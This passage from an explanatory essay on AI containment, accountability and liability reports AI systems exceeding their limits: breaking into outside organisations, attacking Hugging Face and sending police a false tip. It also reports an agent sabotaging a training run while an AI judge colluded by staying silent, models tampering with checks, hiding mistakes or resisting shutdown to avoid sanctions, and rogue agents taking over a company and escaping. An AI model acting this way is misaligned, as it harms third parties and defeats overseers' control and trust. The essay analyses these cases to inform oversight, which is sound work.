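Suppose the operator asks for a better battery design, and the agent instead prints a persuasive argument for opening the door. Opening the door would end the episode and fix the agent's total reward, so power in the outside world could not raise it. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests expected outside information to help their scores.

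The design doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on BoMAI, accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it.

The result needs several assumptions:

- **The room is sealed.** No information gets out while the door is closed. The design blocks every known way for information to cross space, but there could be unknown ones.
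- **The reward is final.** Nothing that happens after the door opens can change the rewards the agent is maximising.
- **The agent is what the mathematics describes.** It really does choose its outputs to maximise reward in the current episode.
- **The truth is among its hypotheses.** The agent learns by comparing possible explanations of its rewards, and an accurate one must be on its list.
- **Explanations that involve the outside world need more memory.** The agent favours explanations that use little memory, so this assumption steers it away from the dangerous ones.

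The last assumption is needed because experience alone can't settle what the agent is being rewarded for. Its reward could be the number the operator types, or the number that will appear in the laboratory's records next week. If the two numbers have always matched, both explanations fit every past episode equally well. But an agent that acted on the second would have a reason to interfere with the records, and so with the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that an equally accurate explanation involving the outside world would take more memory, because it has to model that world as well as the room. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how an agent would represent the world, and the theorem does not hold without it.

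Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent becomes unambitious only "in the limit", meaning after enough episodes. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough, and the early episodes could be dangerous. The full algorithm would also take far too much computation to run. Today's developers use neural networks instead. A network trained to score well may end up pursuing something other than its score, so putting it in a sealed room would not give it BoMAI's guarantee.

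An unambitious agent can still give bad advice. BoMAI is indifferent to what happens after the episode, so it has no reason to make the battery safe if an unsafe design would earn the same reward. It may also learn to impress the operator instead of solving the problem. The theorem is valuable mainly because it contradicts the idea that every highly capable agent must seek power. In this case, removing the incentive to seek power takes both a barrier and a carefully chosen goal.

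### Containment before alignment

Mustafa Suleyman thinks developers are wrong to put alignment before containment. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* defines containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. A later news report, *Microsoft AI CEO*, quotes a post by him: "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely."

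In his 2014 book, Bostrom divides methods of control into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by boxing it, running it on weaker hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, much as alignment does. Bostrom regards capability control as temporary help at best, because people will eventually have to get a superintelligence's goals right unless they plan to keep it in its box forever.

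Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "containment". In *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), an interview with the American radio programme Marketplace, Suleyman defined it as always being able to slow down or stop a technology. This definition covers laws and international agreements as well as technical isolation. He also told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were both "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

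Bostrom would not object to building the box first either. A developer who doesn't yet know a system's aims needs some protection while finding out, as the tests in 2026 showed. The two men differ more over what people should rely on in the end. If a capable system will eventually defeat any barrier, containment only buys time, and developers need to use that time to solve alignment. But if nobody can ever verify a system's aims, alignment amounts to hoping the system complies, and people should rely on the barrier or do without the system.

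Suleyman's ordering seems right for systems that developers can still observe and shut down, because a barrier is easier to test than a motive. Bostrom's argument is stronger when applied to a superintelligence. Suleyman himself says that people would have to keep containing and aligning a self-improving system "in perpetuity", and that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to do it. In September 2026, in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, he still called controlling something more capable than all of humanity "an immense challenge".

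In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He was speaking as a private citizen in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises him as also saying that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

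Isolation during training may not keep a system weak, because a data centre already contains most of what AI research requires, including code, computers and the results of earlier experiments. A system that developed dangerous abilities there might still be unable to use them outside. But the barrier around the data centre would have to hold against an extremely capable opponent, and opening it later would be a momentous decision.

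The location of the barrier also matters. In Christiano's scenario, as Häggström (2026) describes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of rogue agents inside an AI company first gains effective control of the company and then copies itself to the outside. A strong barrier between the company and the internet would help little if the agents already controlled the accounts and computers of the people who operate the barrier.

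### When there is no second attempt

When barriers fail, engineers can usually still try to recover. Bloomfield and Rushby use trains to illustrate two kinds of recovery. A train with a fault may stop, and the operator takes it out of service. If it crashes instead, people may die, but the railway survives and engineers revise the signals. They call this second kind resilience, and it suits new technologies when society can accept some failures. They say it is not directly applicable when the risks are "truly existential, irreversible, or otherwise of high consequence to society".

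Recovering from a failure lets engineers repair the damage and learn how to make the next version fail less often. If the first containment failure permanently ends human control, they can't apply what they learn, and even a small annual risk becomes large over time. Suppose a barrier around a superintelligence has a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years. It has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of lasting 50 years, which leaves about a 40% chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk over 50 years below 1%, the annual risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 5,000.

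The number of developers matters in the same way. If ten developers each run such a system with a 1% annual risk, the chance of at least one failure within ten years is about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, since the annual risk could fall as barriers improve or rise if the systems inside them improve faster. But they show why "in perpetuity" is a hard condition to meet, and why one developer's excellent barrier can't make up for another's poor one.

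Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more limited use for resilience methods, detecting near misses early enough to impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage. The incidents of 2026 were warnings of this kind. Near misses are useful if they come before a serious failure and resemble it. They would be less useful for a system that understood it had one good opportunity and behaved well until then.

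### The case for waiting

Some people conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, because nobody can show that either containment or alignment would hold. This extends the trust-first argument from deploying a system to building one, since a superintelligence could be dangerous during training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for over two decades, takes the strongest position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems would very probably pursue goals, and that those goals would very probably be wrong. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and it calls on governments to prevent that.

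Evidence from narrower systems supports the first step well. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player. The claim about wrong goals is less certain. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 is evidence that training can produce unwanted aims, but newer models behaved better in tests, for reasons that remain unclear. The argument for waiting doesn't depend on MIRI's level of confidence. Even if the chance of permanent disaster were only 10%, most people would want much better evidence before anyone went ahead.

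Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that increasingly capable AI will absorb power from people instead of granting it to them. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that, on this view, people could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still lose control of their future. Suleyman calls superintelligence an "anti-goal" in The Hans India's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control*, while his own division works on what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning systems with limited autonomy focused on particular fields. He expects these systems to be easier to contain and align, but whether they would stay that limited under competitive pressure is an open question.

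Waiting also has drawbacks. People will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have helped to cure, and a developer who stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. It might also be impossible to learn how to contain such a system without building something close to it, although researchers can study theory, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter did, and test barriers on existing models. Competition between developers is a harder problem, which is why MIRI looks to governments rather than individual companies.

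Christiano's proposal is more limited. He wants the leading developers to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models' weights and research secrets. He fears that if they build a very powerful system before then and find it unsafe, somebody will steal it and the developers will no longer be able to slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes progress on alignment among the conditions for ending the pause. Outside experts can test security by trying to steal the weights, but nobody yet has an alignment test that a superintelligence couldn't pass by pretending.

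## Accountability: who answers when an AI system does harm

A containment-first design also specifies which people must answer for the system if a barrier fails. Identifying them is hard because many organisations contribute to an AI system and nobody chose most of what it learned in training.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose the agent on the shared supercomputer corrupts another group's files. The actor might be the scientist who leads the group using the agent, and the forum might be the committee that allots computing time. The committee can demand an explanation,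 ask for the logs and cut that group's allocation.

Not everyone uses "accountability" this way. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. But they also describe some common ground, such as a process in which the actor gives the forum information, the two debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement. Instead of punishing the actor, the forum may want it to correct the error, compensate the victims or guarantee that the error won't happen again.

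Responsibility is broader than accountability because it doesn't need a forum. A researcher who carelessly widened the agent's permissions bears some responsibility for the damage even if nobody asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It is one form of accountability, usually with a court as the forum, and it can fall on a company whose managers did nothing wrong.

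Transparency gives outsiders access to information, but not a right to question anyone. Anthropic, for example, was fairly transparent about its models' break-ins at real organisations, publishing an account of them in July 2026. In a follow-up letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lawmakers asked again whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. They said Anthropic's first response had not addressed the question.

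### Many hands, learned behaviour and the nearest person

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why accountability is hard to assign when computer systems cause harm. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. The manufacturer had removed the hardware locks used in earlier machines and relied on software instead. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to the accidents, and each could easily think the fault lay elsewhere. Nissenbaum calls this the problem of "many hands". She also criticises people who treat software bugs as inevitable or blame the computer, and companies that claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

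An AI agent usually involves even more parties, since one company may train the model, another may connect it to tools, and a third may operate it. The open internet connection behind Anthropic's break-ins came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside tester. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) argues that much of this confusion is avoidable, and that suppliers, integrators and operators should agree explicitly on who is responsible for what, based on what each can actually change.

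In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always do so, and he concluded that nobody would be responsible for some of its behaviour. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face this gap in responsibility.

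His argument is stronger for a particular act by the machine than for the decision to run it. No engineer at OpenAI chose the attack on Hugging Face, but people chose to run those tests with reduced safeguards. Someone who releases an unpredictable system knowingly takes a risk, even without knowing what form the harm will take. A forum can ask whether that risk was reasonable, and the law can make the person pay even if it was.

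Blame can also fall on someone with little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main cases are Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, automation left operators with a confusing picture of what was happening, and many public accounts stressed human error.

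The aftermath of the 2018 Uber accident in Arizona fits her description quite well. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. People are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene.

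A useful test for human oversight, suggested by Cockburn, is whether the person could competently, reliably and authoritatively have changed the outcome. A scientist who has to approve forty requests a day and sees only the agent's own summaries would probably fail it.

### Accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben's idea of accountability asymmetry concerns what deters someone before they act. Suppose a computational scientist is tempted to loosen an energy check so that a failing simulation will finish. She may hold back because colleagues could find out, and she could lose her reputation or her access to the machine. An AI agent with the same task has no career to protect. If it loosens the check, engineers may retrain it or shut it down, but the institutional consequences fall on the scientists and their laboratory.

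Better foresight doesn't remove the asymmetry because, as DeBardeleben points out, predicting a consequence is different from having to bear it. An agent may correctly predict that a looser check will hide a fault and still choose that check if its training favoured finishing runs.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that penalising tampering during training does not yet reliably stop models from doing it, especially on long and difficult tasks. If it did, training could do for a model what fear of dismissal does for a scientist, and the model's reasons for not tampering would hardly matter to the people who use its results. Deterrence doesn't work reliably on people either, and DeBardeleben accepts that the pressure on them is often weak or unfair. He is asking what should replace that pressure when an agent does the work.

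Another possibility is to give agents something to lose. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to account for their actions and demand accounts from others. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. DeBardeleben doubts that this would help soon, because most current systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. He also warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

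For high-risk systems, DeBardeleben's caution seems right. Sanctions are useful only if the agent can't escape them, and a capable agent that acted to avoid them would have a new reason to break through its barriers. Making agents explain what they did is still sensible, as long as someone checks the explanation against an independent record.

### Dividing the work of approval

DeBardeleben's substitute for deterrence is to make sure that the process that proposes an action is never its only approver and auditor. He calls this "engineered heterogeneity". For the simulation agent, it could work as follows:

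1. One component drafts a change, such as a looser tolerance.
2. A critic examines the change together with the diagnostic evidence behind it.
3. A policy gate holds sensitive changes until someone gives further approval.
4. Another component carries out the approved change in a confined project space, under monitoring.
5. An auditor later reads the whole series of changes.

The auditor looks for problems that nobody can see in a single decision. Suppose the agent gets permission in March to extend its runs, in April to loosen a tolerance, and in May to choose which diagnostics to report. Each request may look reasonable, but together the three permissions would let the agent hide a failed simulation.

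These roles help only if the components differ enough to detect one another's mistakes. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Models from different companies may also miss the same problems, so DeBardeleben prefers reviewers with different information and authority as well as different software. He presents the arrangement as a way to reduce risk, not as proof of safety.

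### Is company liability enough?

One objection is that people already answer for the harm machines do. After a crash involving an autopilot, investigators and courts can question the manufacturer and the airline, so the autopilot itself doesn't have to answer for it. On this view, if companies have to pay for the harm their AI systems do, they will have a strong reason to build proper controls, and it doesn't matter that the agent has no career to lose.

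DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, and he does not want to make models legal persons. But he argues that liability affects an agent's actions only through the company's earlier choices. A court may punish the laboratory after an agent has hidden a failed simulation, but something else has to stop the agent from hiding it. The company therefore has to build liability into the system's design, through preventive controls and evidence for later review.

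This doesn't refute the objection, because a company that expected to pay for all the harm would have good reason to add those controls itself. The objection's strength depends largely on whether companies do expect to pay, and there are reasons to doubt that they expect to pay for catastrophic harm.

### Rylands v Fletcher

English law tied liability to containment long before AI. In the 1860s a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable. It upheld the principle that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

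Under this rule, the owner may keep the reservoir without first proving that it is safe, but he must pay for the damage if the water escapes, however careful he was. This is called strict liability. Under the ordinary law of negligence, the victim would have to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care.

Strict liability has two advantages for a poorly understood technology. A court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult when experts disagree. Strict liability also affects how much of an activity people undertake. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a negligence rule lets a careful company ignore the harm that remains after it has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company has to count that harm too, and may decide not to undertake the activity at all.

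Later courts narrowed the rule. They accepted defences such as the unforeseeable act of a stranger. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected the claim of a woman injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In 1993 it added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage, and in 2003 it limited the rule to exceptional dangers and confirmed that it doesn't cover personal injury. Australia's highest court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994. In the United States, many courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting.

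An AI agent breaking out of its sandbox and damaging another company's servers closely resembles an escape. But the English rule protects people's use of land, so a court would have to extend it to cover software. If a thief took a model's weights, the developer might plead the act of a stranger as a defence, though it could hardly call the theft unforeseeable if its own security policy was written to prevent it. The case is therefore more useful as a model for new law than as a basis for suing an AI developer today.

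### Strict liability for AI

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. He recognises that this would not be enough for the largest risks, because no company can pay damages that exceed everything it owns, and courts may not be functioning after the worst catastrophes.

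Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. The court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the developer risked. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The other $950 billion would go unpaid, so the developer can ignore $95 million of expected harm ($950 billion ÷ 10,000). If the same weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, the court would have to add $9.5 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer take the $95 million into account ($95 million ÷ 0.01).

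In this example the punitive damages are 950 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a substantial change in the law. Judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability.

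Weil's proposal for punitive damages also depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe and having the same cause. If a developer could prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger, punitive damages would encourage it to do so. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay before any accident. But insurers have little data for setting prices, and their assets are limited too.

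American nuclear law spreads the cost of a serious accident across the industry, because a single operator may not have enough assets to cover it. Reactor operators must carry insurance, and after such an accident at any plant they must all contribute, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. The law also caps what the industry has to pay, so the public still bears part of the risk of a larger disaster.

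Causation can also be hard to prove. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the victims may not know which company's model it used, whether the model was a stolen copy, or whether a user had told the agent to attack. Under strict liability, they do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove who caused the harm. The developer may hold the only records that could show this.

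### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

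Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, but it might struggle if it kept no logs.

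The directive is much less help against many of the harms in this dispute. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for work. A company such as Hugging Face couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models that nobody can fully inspect will probably try this defence.

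The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Cockburn takes Europe's failure to agree on a general approach as a further reason not to rely on liability alone. He also wants specialised tribunals for people harmed by AI, with independent experts and the power to demand disclosure, because few individuals can afford to sue a large company.

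### Incident reporting in California

California requires some developers to report incidents whether or not anyone sues. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the developer of a frontier model has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

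- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

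These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, SB 53 would apparently not require the developer to report the theft until it led to serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could count only as deception of the developer, and lawyers could dispute even that.

Under SB 53, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law also protects certain safety employees who report dangers.

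In Bovens's terms, the main forum is the state government rather than the public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Among the actors, OpenAI has made OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. These assignments identify the company a regulator should pursue, but not the person who can refuse to launch a system.

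### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in Philadelphia shows how little these rules require when an AI system does something plainly wrong but causes no serious harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have information about a case.

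According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description of the killer, although the site contained no such description. A list of permitted actions would have blocked the submission unless someone had chosen to allow it.

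Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and informed the police on 7 October by the police's account, or 8 October by its own. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The site's screening, not any action by Anthropic, had prevented further harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

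SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody was hurt and the model had misled the police rather than its developer. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the law's computing threshold. Even if the 15-day limit had applied, Anthropic would have met it, because the limit runs from discovery and the company informed the police nine or ten days later. Most of the delay came before discovery, when no deadline was running, so a developer that rarely checks its logs can leave an incident unreported for years and still comply.

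Liability law would have added nothing either. The new European directive would not apply to the same incident in a European city, because Haiku 4.5 was on the market before December 2026 and a police department is not an individual. Nothing had escaped in the sense of *Rylands v Fletcher*, because Anthropic had given the model access to live websites. There was also no damage to compensate. In Pennsylvania, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. No person at Anthropic is known to have had that knowledge, and nobody can prosecute the model, which illustrates DeBardeleben's asymmetry.

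Some accountability followed. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip. So the police got an explanation and passed judgement, but there is no public sign that they could impose a penalty. Anthropic chose the main consequence itself, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

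Anthropic described the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside other incidents, some on government websites, and said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The company had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, and was more open than the law appears to have required. But Anthropic itself had found the incidents, assessed their severity and decided how much to publish. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

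### Decisions to make before a system starts

Much of what a forum needs after an incident must exist before it. For instance, a court can only order a company to hand over logs that it kept. The table shows how five decisions made in advance apply to the research group's agent on the shared supercomputer.

| Decision | What the group settles in advance |
| --- | --- |
| A named owner | The group's leader answers to the computing centre for what the agent does |
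| A record of permissions | Each entry gives the permission, the reason, the expiry date and the person who granted it |
| Preserved logs | The centre keeps them where the agent can't alter them, and a named scientist reviews them every week |
| Authority to stop | Any operator on duty can halt the agent without asking the group |
| A duty to report | The owner tells everyone affected within a day of discovering damage |

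The owner needs enough power to be fairly held responsible. If the group's leader can't refuse a permission or pay for better monitoring, naming her as owner only decides in advance who will take the blame. For a high-risk system, the owner should be senior enough to cancel a launch. The computing centre also has to be able to question her and withdraw the group's access, because otherwise she has no real forum to answer to.

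A record of permissions helps with the problem of many hands. In the Philadelphia case, it would show who let the model use live websites and who approved the list of forbidden actions. The record may also make people more careful, since their names are attached to each decision. DeBardeleben would store the authorisation and its context with the log of each action, so that a reviewer can see what the agent did and why the system allowed it.

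Logs are little use unless someone reads them. A weekly review of every form the model submitted could have cut the 72 days to about seven, if the reviewer had recognised the problem. After the alert of June 2026, OpenAI's staff let the run continue. Staff who can stop a run need to know that they won't be punished for a false alarm, because this makes them more likely to halt an expensive one.

A duty to report can discourage people from looking for incidents if every report leads to punishment. Since 1976, American aviation has partly avoided this by letting pilots and other staff report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. AI developers could have a similar arrangement for near misses, but it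 would have to leave victims free to claim compensation.

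## Can trust grow out of contained use?

Supporters of the containment-first view don't usually expect the first set of limits to be permanent. They would give a system narrow authority, keep a record of what it does, and widen its authority as the record allows. The research group with the shared supercomputer might let its agent read logs in January, change settings on disposable copies in March and submit jobs under a low cap in June, if each stage went well. The argument runs as follows:

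1. Tight limits keep the harm from a failure small, so people can use the system before they trust it.
2. Its behaviour within those limits is evidence of how it will behave with a little more authority.
3. Enough good behaviour therefore justifies a small increase, and the same reasoning applies at the next stage.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe four stages through which an agent gains autonomy. It first advises people, then shares decisions with them, then acts alone in a constrained environment under human review, and finally works independently while people set the policy. They model the stages on the gradual development of self-driving cars and want human involvement to shrink only after measured improvement. Deciding how much improvement is enough is partly a mathematical question.

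### How failure-free use adds up

Testing an airliner for a billion hours before it enters service is impossible, but Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it is also unnecessary, because those hours are spread over the working lives of all aircraft of that type. In the first year only a few are flying, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. With strong prior assurance, *n* hours without failure support confidence in about 10*n* more, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year. The first year's flying then supports a longer period with more aircraft, and so on, in a process called bootstrapping. If each stage multiplied the hours by ten, five stages would cover the billion.

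The tenfold figure comes from conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference revises an initial probability as evidence arrives. An assessor normally has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In the conservative version, the assessor gives only *p*, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and assumes the worst about everything else.

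Suppose the system has run for *n* hours without failure. If it does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that the fault would stay hidden for that long. The chance of a failure in the next *kn* hours is then

(1 − *p*)(*x* − *x*^(*k*+1)) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*)

The worst faults are moderately rare, because a common fault would probably have shown up already and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for a while. With *p* = 0.93 and *k* = 10, the worst value of *x* is about 0.79, and the chance of a failure is about 5%.

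In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how confident engineers must be in a system's safety beforehand to justify different amounts of further use.

| Further use without failure | Prior confidence needed for 95% assurance | Prior confidence needed for 99% assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10*n* | 93% | 99% |
| 5*n* | 92% | 98% |
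| *n* | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2*n* | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04*n* | 7% | 53% |

Most of an assessor's final confidence in the system comes from the confidence they had at the start. An assessor who begins with even odds that the system is free of dangerous faults can extend its use by only a fifth at a time. To extend use tenfold at 99% assurance, the assessor needs about 99% prior confidence, so the record of safe use adds almost nothing. Even 99% is far too low if a failure would be catastrophic.

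The extension is also measured in hours of operation, not calendar time, which matters for software that a developer can copy freely. Suppose 100 copies of an agent run for a year without failure. A tenfold extension covers 1,000 agent-years, and if the developer then releases 10,000 copies, they will use it up in about five weeks. Bishop and colleagues found a smaller effect in vehicle fleets. With a fivefold extension and steady production, five years without failure support about 7.2 more, but only 5.8 if the manufacturer then doubles production.

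Safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when engineers have justified confidence beforehand, but points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and consider this difference ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

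### What AI components lack

AI components lack the prior assurance that aircraft engineers get from understanding a design. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that the software in self-driving cars can't be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

Bishop and colleagues offer a weaker starting point for such cars. Suppose simulations and track tests make an assessor 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. For a short period, this confidence is nearly as good as 80% confidence that the car has no faults, and it supports a threefold extension at 90% assurance. One car could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 vehicle-months would support another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars. Treating the two kinds of confidence as nearly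 equal works only for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles with simple tasks in protected places, such as trucks in a mine, much better than it suits cars on public roads.

*Certified Control* (2021) says that changing a self-driving car's code resets its record. Retraining a model does the same. This rule is a little too strict, because statisticians can carry over some confidence when they have good evidence that the change was an improvement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews work of this kind. But for a retrained language model, most evidence of improvement would come from tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

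Even perfect bootstrapping would not fully support the containment-first view, because it relies on the future resembling the past. It can justify more hours of the same work under the same limits, but a new permission changes the conditions. If the supercomputer agent has read logs for a year without a mistake, we still have very little evidence of how it will behave when it can alter the simulation.

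Engineers can be confident in a simple guard before the system is used, even if they can't be that confident in the model. Each period of successful use can then increase their confidence in the guarded system and let them use it more widely, but the system's good record doesn't justify removing the guard.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has put staged authority into practice with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can give companies a temporary, custom set of rules for products that have no clear route through existing law, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Legion has an agreement to renew prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The table combines Nolla's terms,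 from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), with Legion's, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Stage | Nolla | Legion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors review each case before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each | First 250 requests |
| Doctors review each case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
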